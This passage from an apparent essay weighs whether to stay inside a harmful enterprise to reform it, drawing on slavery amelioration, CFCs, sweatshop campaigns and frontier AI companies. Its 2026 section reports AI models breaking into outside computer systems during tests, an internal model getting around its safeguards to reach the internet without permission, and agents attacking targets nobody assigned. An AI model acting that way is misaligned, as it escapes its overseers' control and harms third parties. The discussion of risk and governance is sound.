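Planters and politicians who resisted abolition often promised "amelioration", meaning better treatment of enslaved people. In 1797 Charles Rose Ellis, a member of parliament who owned plantations in Jamaica, persuaded the House of Commons to ask the colonial assemblies for reforms. He argued that if more enslaved children survived, planters would no longer need to import people from Africa. Ellis offered his plan as an alternative to abolishing the slave trade, which William Wilberforce was then trying to do.

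The Leeward Islands passed the best-known of the resulting laws in 1798. It set minimum allowances of food and clothing, required medical care, gave pregnant women lighter work and penalized cruelty. But the law depended on local courts, which planters and their associates controlled. In 1810 Edward Huggins, a planter on Nevis, had about thirty people flogged in the public marketplace, one of them with 365 lashes. Prosecutors charged him under the law, but a jury acquitted him.

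In 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had taken over from Wilberforce as leader of the antislavery campaign in parliament, proposed freeing all children born to enslaved women after a certain date. George Canning, speaking for the government, substituted resolutions that promised better treatment at once and freedom at some later time, with due regard for the owners' property. Ministers wanted the colonies to stop the flogging of women, keep records of punishments, allow enslaved people to marry and give evidence in court, and make it easier to buy their freedom.

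The results of reform depended on who could enforce it. In Trinidad, which the British government ruled directly, ministers imposed a code in 1824 that banned the flogging of women and the use of the whip to drive people at work. They also appointed an official called the Protector of Slaves, and later extended similar rules to other colonies under direct rule. In Jamaica, which had its own assembly, ministers could do little more than ask, and the assembly refused to stop the flogging of women.

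Even direct rule gave limited protection. Randy Browne's *Surviving Slavery in the British Caribbean* (2017) examines complaints that enslaved people brought to officials in Berbice, a colony on the South American mainland. Some won their cases, and the officials punished their owners. But those who complained risked a flogging if the official did not believe them.

It is hard to tell whether enslaved people lived longer as a result. Barry Higman's *Slave Populations of the British Caribbean* (1984) shows that the enslaved population fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to about 665,000 in 1834. One would not expect that fall if planters had kept Ellis's promise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the laws, because the population aged after Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807 and some people gained their freedom. J. R. Ward's *British West Indian Slavery, 1750–1834* (1988) argues that planters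 did improve food and medical care on many estates, partly because this made the estates more productive. If Ward is right, some enslaved people were better off, but their owners also had less reason to give slavery up.

Historians disagree about whether amelioration delayed emancipation. Michael Taylor's *The Interest* (2020) describes how planters and their allies used the promise of gradual improvement to hold off abolition, much as Heyrick complained at the time. Christa Dierksheide's *Amelioration and Empire* (2014) shows that many slaveholders saw amelioration as a way to make slavery last. But Parliament included many allies of the planters and probably would not have freed everyone in 1823, whatever campaigners demanded. Even Buxton's proposal would have left the adults enslaved.

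The planters' refusal to cooperate with Canning's reforms may even have shortened slavery. In Demerara in 1823, thousands of enslaved people rose up after hearing that their masters were withholding new rights. By about 1830 many British campaigners had given up on gradual measures and were demanding immediate abolition. A much larger rising followed in Jamaica in 1831. Parliament passed the Emancipation Act in 1833, paid the owners £20 million, and made most of the people it freed work unpaid for their former owners until 1838. If the Jamaican assembly had accepted the reforms and applied them honestly, British voters might have been content to wait longer.

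### Chlorofluorocarbons

The outcome was much better for the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

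DuPont went on making CFCs for more than a decade. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978. DuPont had begun looking for substitutes, but it sharply cut back this work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont announced its support for international limits the following year. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

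In early March 1988 DuPont still had not promised to stop making CFCs. Its chairman told three American senators, who had reminded him of the company's old pledge, that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would end production. This was six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, although DuPont's earlier support for limits had helped the negotiators. Governments later tightened the treaty, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

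James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont backed regulation of CFCs largely because it expected to gain from it. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still on sale. A treaty took the cheaper product away from every manufacturer at once. DuPont was therefore like our firm when it can stop safely only if its rival stops too, except that governments made the agreement instead of the firms.

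Scientists could also check whether everyone was obeying, because CFCs accumulate in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

DuPont's case is inconclusive evidence that a harmful firm should stay and use its influence. The company made only about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and nobody knows whether its rivals would have filled the gap if it had acted early on its promise to stop making them. Leaving in 1980 might have weakened the industry's resistance to regulation, or it might have meant giving up research that later produced the substitutes. Some of those substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce.

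### Campaigns against Indonesian factories

Larger studies are less open to the charge that someone picked a famous example. In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike, Reebok and Adidas of buying from Indonesian factories that paid and treated their workers badly. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) uses the government's survey of manufacturers to compare how wages changed after the campaigns began at clothing, textile and shoe factories that were likely targets and at other factories. Because the study compares changes in wages rather than levels, factories that had always paid more could not distort the result.

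They found that the campaigns raised real wages considerably and had no significant effect on total employment. However, investment and profits fell, and small factories became more likely to close. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2004, they estimated that the campaigns and a higher minimum wage had together raised the real wages of unskilled workers in targeted factories by 50 per cent. Part of that increase was therefore due to the higher minimum wage, which they also found had reduced unskilled employment.

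The campaigners did not choose factories at random, so the targeted ones may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed. The main results also concern pay, not injuries or abuse, and come from the years before the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a harmful business can improve while it keeps operating. It supports pressure from campaigners more than good intentions among managers, since most of the factories raised pay only when campaigners attacked buyers with reputations to protect.

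### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that is doing badly. People can leave, which he called exit, or press it to change, which he called voice. A threat to leave can make a complaint more effective, so an organisation may ignore someone who would never leave.

Hirschman was struck by former American official James Thomson's account of the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war often stayed in government because they thought they could do more good there, but their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them in advance. President Johnson is said to have greeted one doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Our safety manager faces a similar danger, because the owners could listen to her politely at every meeting and never change their minds. We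 can't judge from an anecdote like this how often insiders fail.

Shareholders are easier to study because investors keep records of what they ask companies to do. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined 2,152 attempts by a large institutional investor to change the environmental, social or governance practices of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18 per cent succeeded. Attempts were more likely to succeed if the company cared about its reputation and could afford the change, and, on environmental and social issues, if investors worked together. After a successful attempt, the company's share price tended to do unusually well over the following year.

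An attempt counted as a success if the company did what the investor had asked, whether or not this reduced harm. The investor also chose which companies to approach and probably avoided some hopeless cases, so a less skilful investor, or one who asked a company to give up its main product, might succeed well under 18 per cent of the time. A low success rate does not make trying pointless for an investor who would have held the shares anyway, since that investor loses little if the attempt fails. It is a more serious problem for someone who would otherwise leave and whose only justification for staying is the change she hopes to bring about.

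Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare the two strategies mathematically in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In a simplified example, a million people each own one share in a company, and a cleaner factory would cost the company £10 million but spare its neighbours £30 million of harm. If the shareholders vote for the cleaner factory, each of them loses £10, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, gains about £20 million overall. A shareholder who cares even slightly about other people will vote for it.

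Selling is less effective. If a concerned shareholder sells her share, someone who cares less can buy it. The share price may fall a little, but a profit-maximising company will build the cleaner factory only if enough people refuse to hold its shares that staying dirty costs it more than £10 million. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voice achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, the concerned shareholders lose the vote and exit works better, though neither strategy generally achieves the best outcome.

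This result holds in a model where shareholders can vote on the harm and each owns only a small part of any one company. Our firm has ten owners, so each would lose £1 million in the same vote and would need to care much more about the neighbours. The safety manager has no vote, so she can use voice only by persuading others, and the theorem is no reason to expect that to work.

Few studies examine companies that left a harmful trade, but one concerns CVS, an American pharmacy chain that stopped selling tobacco in 2014. Jennifer Polinski and colleagues (2017), several of whom worked for CVS, found that people who had bought cigarettes only there were 38 per cent more likely than comparable smokers to stop buying them, even though other shops nearby sold the same brands. We can infer little from this result about a manufacturer's withdrawal, since a shop is easier to replace than a manufacturer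 in some ways and harder in others. But it suggests that a company should not assume that others would make all its sales if it left.

### Moral licensing

Some psychologists think that doing good makes people more willing to do wrong afterwards, an effect called moral licensing. If so, our firm's reforms might make its owners more careless about everything else. In an experiment by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin (2009), students wrote about themselves using either flattering or neutral words, and the researchers then asked them to give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for those who used neutral words.

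Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies of moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. The studies had more than 7,000 participants in total and showed a small to medium effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. But published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals had left out disappointing results. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this with two methods. One reduced the effect to 0.18 standard deviations, and the other to roughly zero.

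Attempts to repeat well-known experiments have also failed. Blanken and her colleagues tried three times to reproduce the effect that Sachdeva's team had found, without success. Jan Urban, Štěpán Bahník and Markéta Braun Kohlová (2019) failed in three attempts to confirm an earlier finding that people who buy environmentally friendly products are more likely to cheat afterwards.

A result about students and small donations would not tell us much about companies, even if it were reliable. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) studied 49 large American firms and found that those with a better record of social responsibility were more likely to behave irresponsibly later. But the sample is small, and a firm that expects trouble may spend more on good works beforehand. So moral licensing is a weak reason to think reform will backfire. The low-tar case gives a better reason to worry, because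 the reform itself gave smokers a false belief about their health, and many acted on it.

### What the successes had in common

People who want a harmful enterprise to reform often trust outside enforcement, independent measurement of the harm and a profitable substitute. The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Outside enforcement | Independent measurement | Profitable substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
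| Low-tar cigarettes | Little before 2006 | Of machine smoking, not of what smokers inhaled | No | No proven benefit to health |
| Philip Morris International | Varies by country | Mostly the company's own sales figures | Yes, but cigarettes stayed profitable too | 14 per cent fewer cigarettes than in 2019 |
| Leeward Islands law of 1798 | Only by local courts | Very little | No | Little protection from cruelty |
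| Colonies under direct rule after 1823 | By British officials | Partly, through officials' records | No | Some limits on punishment, but slavery continued |
| CFCs | By governments under a treaty | Yes, in the atmosphere | Yes | Production almost ended |
| Indonesian factories | By campaigners, buyers and the minimum wage law | Yes, in a government survey | Not relevant | Higher wages, with some closures |

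The clearest success, the end of CFCs, had all three advantages, so we can't tell from it which mattered most or whether two would have been enough. The six cases also aren't a fair sample. Historians write about slavery because it was terrible and about the ozone treaty because it worked, but hardly anyone records a chemical plant becoming safer. The harms also differ too much for a simple count of successes and failures. A shoe factory can raise wages and keep making shoes, but no reform could make owning people acceptable.

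Comparisons within a single case are more informative. DuPont worked on substitutes when it expected regulation, cut back when the threat receded, and supported limits when the threat returned. The same British ministers achieved more in Trinidad than in Jamaica, because they could give orders in Trinidad but only advice in Jamaica. Other things changed too, including the scientific evidence about ozone, but both comparisons suggest that outside enforcement makes a difference.

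The case for independent measurement is also fairly good, provided that it measures the harm itself. Atmospheric readings revealed unreported CFC-11, but the cigarette test misled even the health authorities. The evidence for substitutes is weaker. Heated tobacco probably helped to reduce smoking in Japan, but Philip Morris International, which has a profitable substitute, still makes more than three times as many cigarettes as smoke-free products. A company that can profit from both has little reason to stop selling the old product until a law or its customers force it to.

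Our firm's neighbours could use these cases to decide what to ask for. If the firm offers to report how much poison each drum contains, they should ask instead for an independent count of illnesses and deaths near the plant. If it says it supports a ban on the solvent, they could ask whether it has stopped paying lobbyists to oppose one.

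## AI companies that say they build frontier models to make them safer

Cigarettes are plainly harmful, but people disagree about whether developing frontier AI is harmful at all. Some expect it to do far more good than harm. Others think there is a serious chance that it will end in catastrophe, and several leaders of AI companies hold both views.

In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI was "turbulent and inevitable", and doubted whether existing institutions were mature enough for it. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also that people might lose control of it or use it for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining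 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15 to 25 per cent.

A company can consistently believe that its models pose a serious risk and that most people will probably end up better off, but it doesn't follow that the company may build them. Suppose I point a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at a stranger and promise him £10 million if he survives. Some people might accept the bet, but I would wrong him by pulling the trigger without asking. An enterprise can likewise be harmful because it exposes people to a serious risk, even if most of them will probably end up better off.

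Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI can also think that the industry is moving too fast. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion). This calculation leaves out future generations, who strengthen the case for delay, and people whom AI might lift out of poverty, who weaken it.

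### The companies' case

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why he founded Anthropic despite the danger. He argues that developers can change the chance of disaster, unlike the odds in a throw of dice, because it depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If Anthropic does this well and other companies copy it, he argues, the total risk will be lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

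His baseline is therefore what would happen without the company, so his argument needs a claim about who would replace it. He thinks several others can build powerful AI, and that careful companies that refuse to may leave it to authoritarian states. Anthropic has warned that if Chinese companies get enough computing power to overtake American ones, authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. His claim is stronger than the cigarette maker's, because a rival's cigarettes are about as deadly as one's own, whereas a careless company's AI might be far more dangerous than a careful company's.

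The companies also say they need advanced models to do useful safety research. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless source of insight. If so, researchers could spend years on the models that already exist, and his argument gives little reason to train the next one soon. Researchers outside the company that trained a model could also do this work, provided the company lets them examine it properly.

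A careful company may also change how its competitors behave, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that it published the first policy of its kind for managing dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and that more than 16 companies later committed to safety plans. Governments were also pressing for such plans, so we can't tell how many companies would have adopted them without Anthropic's example.

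Finally, a company that builds frontier models can press for regulation with an authority that outsiders lack. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026, Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test them for four kinds of danger and the government to be able to block any that failed.

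OpenAI makes a somewhat different case. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. They say that competition between companies gives people choice and helps to stop anyone from concentrating power. They also want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Their reason for staying is only partly that someone else would do it worse, since they think that having several competitors is itself a protection.

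### The critics' case

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and so pushes its rivals to run both races. That is a bad trade if the "top" isn't safe enough, and he thinks it isn't. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that his strategy works best for the company in the lead but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

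Dearnaley defends Anthropic with some rough numbers. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. It then seems a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone. But Anthropic may not be first. Let *q* be the chance that it is, and let *d* be the amount by which its presence lowers everyone's chances by speeding up the race. If Anthropic leaves, the chance of a good outcome is 0.6. If it stays, the chance is

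0.8*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) − *d* = 0.6 + 0.2*q* − *d*.

Staying is better only if *d* is less than 0.2*q*. If Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of being first, staying is better only if it lowers everyone's chances by less than 5 percentage points. If Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful, staying can still be better even if it does somewhat more damage in other ways. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and most of the dispute between Amodei and his critics is about how large they are.

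Critics also doubt that one can separate safety work from selling AI. A hospital or bank will not buy a model that ignores instructions or leaks private records, so research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and Amodei says he wants AI companies to compete on safety. The sales then pay for the next, more capable model. The safety manager at our solvent firm faced the same problem when her work helped the firm obtain the certificate it needed to trade.

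The people at risk have not agreed to bear that risk. If there were a 15 per cent chance over ten years of a disaster that killed everyone, each person's risk would be about 1.6 per cent a year, 160 times the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests for members of the public. Amodei's estimates cover the whole industry and include outcomes less extreme than everyone's death, but a company responsible for only a tenth of that risk would still be at 16 times the limit. He writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. An essay from the Toda Peace Institute credits him with accepting that governments should be able to restrain dangerous systems, but objects to his plan for democracies to write the rules together. The rest of the world would also bear the risks and is unlikely to cooperate with rules it had no part in making.

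A company's promises may also weaken when they become expensive. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why he thinks he would notice if it couldn't. The companies' finances make this more worrying. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before it called on the industry to slow down in June.

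Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic and has long funded research on the dangers of AI. An investor like him can argue that his money only displaces money from someone who cares less about safety. But Tallinn has conceded that his investing can fairly be criticised if one treats a person's choice as a policy that similar people share. Suppose ten cautious investors each put £100 million into an AI company. If one of them refuses, a less cautious investor takes his place, but if all ten refuse, the company may never start. If they all think alike, each should perhaps ask what happens when people like him invest, rather than what happens when he alone does.

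Tallinn's concession doesn't show that he should not have invested. If every cautious investor stayed away, the careless ones might fund the same research a year or two later and have more control over it. Whether he should have stayed away depends on whether there were enough cautious investors to hold the industry back. There may have been enough in 2010, when few investors took the idea of human-level AI seriously, but there are surely too few now.

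### Two models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

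A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins safely.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *L*, so winning is worth less than *s* − *L* to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The second team therefore prefers to overtake if *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so a leader who wants to win can choose a safety level no higher than *L*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Increasing the lead to 0.6 reduces that chance to 40 per cent, while keeping the lead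 at 0.2 and reducing enmity to 0.4 brings it to 50 per cent.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

In the model, a careful company just ahead of a ruthless one can win only by taking great risks itself, because the calculation uses the second team's enmity. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so any lead is small. A company in second place puts no pressure on the leader, though, if it is willing to lose and the leader knows it. OpenAI once promised something like this. Its charter, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, commits it to stop competing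 with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. But the charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies.

A different kind of model describes how a company responds to better safety research. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, so that new safety rules had not reduced deaths. An AI company could similarly respond to better safety research by building a more capable AI system than it would otherwise have dared to.

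Here is a simple version with invented numbers. A model of capability *c* has a chance *hc*² of causing a disaster, and the company would lose 500 units if one happened. At first *h* is 1 per cent, and the company does best to choose a capability of 1, so the chance of disaster is also 1 per cent. Safety researchers then halve *h*. The capability the company now chooses, and therefore the new chance of disaster, depends on how much it earns from extra capability.

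| The company's earnings | Capability it now chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10*c*, so each step is worth as much as the last | 2 | 2 per cent |
| 10 log *c*, so each step is worth less | 1.4 | 1 per cent |
| 20 − 10/*c*, so the value of each step falls quickly | 1.3 | 0.8 per cent |
| Any of these, but a law limits capability to 1 | 1 | 0.5 per cent |

In the first case, the research makes any given model half as dangerous but doubles the overall danger. The public gets the full safety benefit only if something stops the company from using it to build a more capable model. Taking a higher risk can be justified, since the more capable model may also do more good, but the company in this example considers only its own gains and losses.

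Neither model is evidence about how dangerous real companies are. In the first, the race has a single finishing line and safety work always slows companies down, while real companies release AI systems repeatedly and may lose customers if those systems misbehave. The second's results depend entirely on how fast risk and profit grow with capability, which nobody knows. But together the models show that a company can do excellent safety research and still leave the public in more danger.

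### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need. It used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One defense of the change is that a company level with its rivals does little good by pausing alone. But if the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the condition for a pause may almost never be met. The critics had correctly predicted that Anthropic would loosen its commitments when they became burdensome.

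KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns for safety* recounts that models from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests in the spring and summer. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. These decisions cost OpenAI money and slowed its work, and no law required them. They are evidence against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns, though OpenAI made them only after things had gone wrong.

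In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the most serious of the summer's break-ins, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments and companies together limit the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed. OpenAI's quick response is better evidence for a race to the top than the safety plans of earlier years, though OpenAI had also just had an alarming summer of its own. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to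 protect.

At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as the companies' commitment to police themselves.

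On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use the time to protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones.

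Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when it is ready. But the article also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. It is harder to tell how much it hurt the company. Anthropic released two updated models that same month, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its shares closed nearly 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. Part of that rise came from the many funds that had to buy the shares because an index provider was adding the company to its lists.

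The effect on the frontier is also limited. A delay by one company slows the whole field only if that company is ahead, and only until the next one catches up. If Anthropic leads by a month, a six-week delay holds back the frontier by a month at most. The 14-day wait is shorter still, and would lengthen each cycle by at most about 12 per cent if Anthropic trained a frontier model every four months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit. He wants a law limiting every company, which would do much more.

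### What the four answers require

If it is right to stay in a harmful enterprise when leaving would be worse, a frontier developer has to show that the world is safer with it than without it. No company has published an estimate of this that an outsider could check. A serious estimate would include the company's chance of being first, how much sooner its rivals released their models because of it, and which of its precautions they copied. Researchers could partly test the last two by comparing dates and interviewing people who have worked at several companies. Until someone does, Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk and the opposite claim are both reasonable hypotheses with some evidence behind them.

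This answer also requires a standing offer to stop if the others will, because companies that wait for each other face an assurance problem. Anthropic seems to have made a version of this offer in June. Tech Trenches says the pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it on the grounds that one of them never will. That is too harsh, because this answer requires only a conditional offer, but the offer has to be specific enough for a rival to accept. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer pause some of its work whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that others who learn of the danger pause too, and that they resume only once they have adequate precautions. A company could publish the tests that would make it pause and name the rivals whose agreement it needs.

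Competition law is an obstacle to competing companies agreeing to pause. Felstead explains that American authorities might treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output, and that even the possibility may deter companies from cooperating. This excuses a company from signing a private agreement with its rivals now, but not from asking Congress for an exemption.

It is also unclear what the companies would agree to. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. If Amodei answered yes, his company's reason for continuing would be its rivals' refusal to stop, like our solvent firm's. If he answered no, he would be saying that Anthropic should build powerful AI even if nobody else did, and he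 would have to defend the risk without appealing to competition from China or OpenAI.

The view that one must stop taking part is harder to apply to AI than to solvents. People killed by our firm's solvent can complain that the firm sacrificed them to save others from its rival's. If an AI disaster would kill everybody, no one would be sacrificed to save others. Each person would face the same danger whichever company caused it, and would want the careful company to stay if it lowered the total risk. The complaint still applies to smaller disasters, because the people whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack by one company's model are probably not those whom a rival's model would have harmed.

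Someone who holds this view will therefore ask mainly whether the company has permission. A company can't consult 8 billion people, and its customers can't agree on behalf of everyone else. The nearest substitute is a public authority that can refuse, which Amodei has said he wants. To meet this requirement, a company would have to accept a refusal, not merely campaign for a law in general terms. It would help to know whether the company's lobbyists privately support the provisions its chief executive supports in his essays. Even then, a country that passed such a law would represent only some of the people at risk.

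On the view that weighs complicity, a frontier developer is fully responsible for whatever is wrong with training and selling its own models, because it does these things itself rather than just contributing to someone else's wrong. It also contributes to its rivals' models if it publishes methods they use or makes them hurry. An investor such as Tallinn is a contributor, and how responsible he is depends on whether the company could have found the money elsewhere.

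Purpose matters here too. As with the owners of our solvent firm, we could ask whether the company would give up its business if that became the safer course. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this is a different condition, because Anthropic might think safe AI was possible and still be making the world less safe by racing to build it. It also matters who could decide to stop. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold its shares in November, and many of the buyers presumably want a return. Outsiders have more reason to rely on the company's stated purpose if its directors can halt a profitable product for safety's sake and the shareholders can't remove them for it.

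The companies don't claim to be getting out of frontier AI, so they fail the conditions for extrication. Delaying a model until January is not a step towards giving up such models. But one could apply the idea more narrowly. Perhaps the wrong is building powerful AI this fast, with the builders as the only judges of whether it is safe, rather than building it at all. Amodei comes close to saying so when he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A company that accepted this could continue for a limited time while it worked to put someone else in charge.

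Anthropic would have to show that it was handing over control, and the delay gives it a chance to do so. It has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Before then, it could publish the standard it means to meet, and let its outside evaluators decide whether it has succeeded. If they decided it hadn't, and Anthropic waited while a rival trained a larger model, that would be much better evidence of its intentions than another essay.

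## People who do safety work inside AI companies

An employee of a frontier developer can quit but cannot stop the company, so she can take its plans largely as given, like the safety manager at our solvent firm. She has to decide whether her own work there does enough good. She might be right to work there even if the company is wrong to stay in business, and she might be able to do more good elsewhere even if the company is right to continue.

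### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He had spent about seven years studying the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In an essay about the move, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser world would not yet let any company try. In his view, the only viable justification for trying was that someone else would do it anyway.

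He still thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He thought the company was unusually likely to do the good that frontier developers are well placed to do, such as showing governments how models misbehave. In his judgment, this outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race. But he was wary of arguments that relied on the company accepting crippling losses for the sake of safety.

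Carlsmith thought he could work at Anthropic without first settling whether it did net harm. In a footnote, he explained that a new employee should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever her employer is already doing. If the company does harm, she will probably add to it, unless her own work does enough to counteract it. Even then, taking the job could be wrong for a reason unrelated to results. Some decision theorists would also tell her to treat her choice as a policy that similar people share. Jaan Tallinn conceded that this objection applied to his investing.

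He didn't work through these problems. He relied on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knew were right to do safety work at AI companies, and that others were right to work for institutions more likely than Anthropic to do net harm. If that intuition is reliable, he argued, an objection to working at Anthropic needs more than the claims that it does net harm and that nobody should work for a company that does. This is a fair reply to a sweeping objection, but people's intuitions about their own acquaintances are not very reliable.

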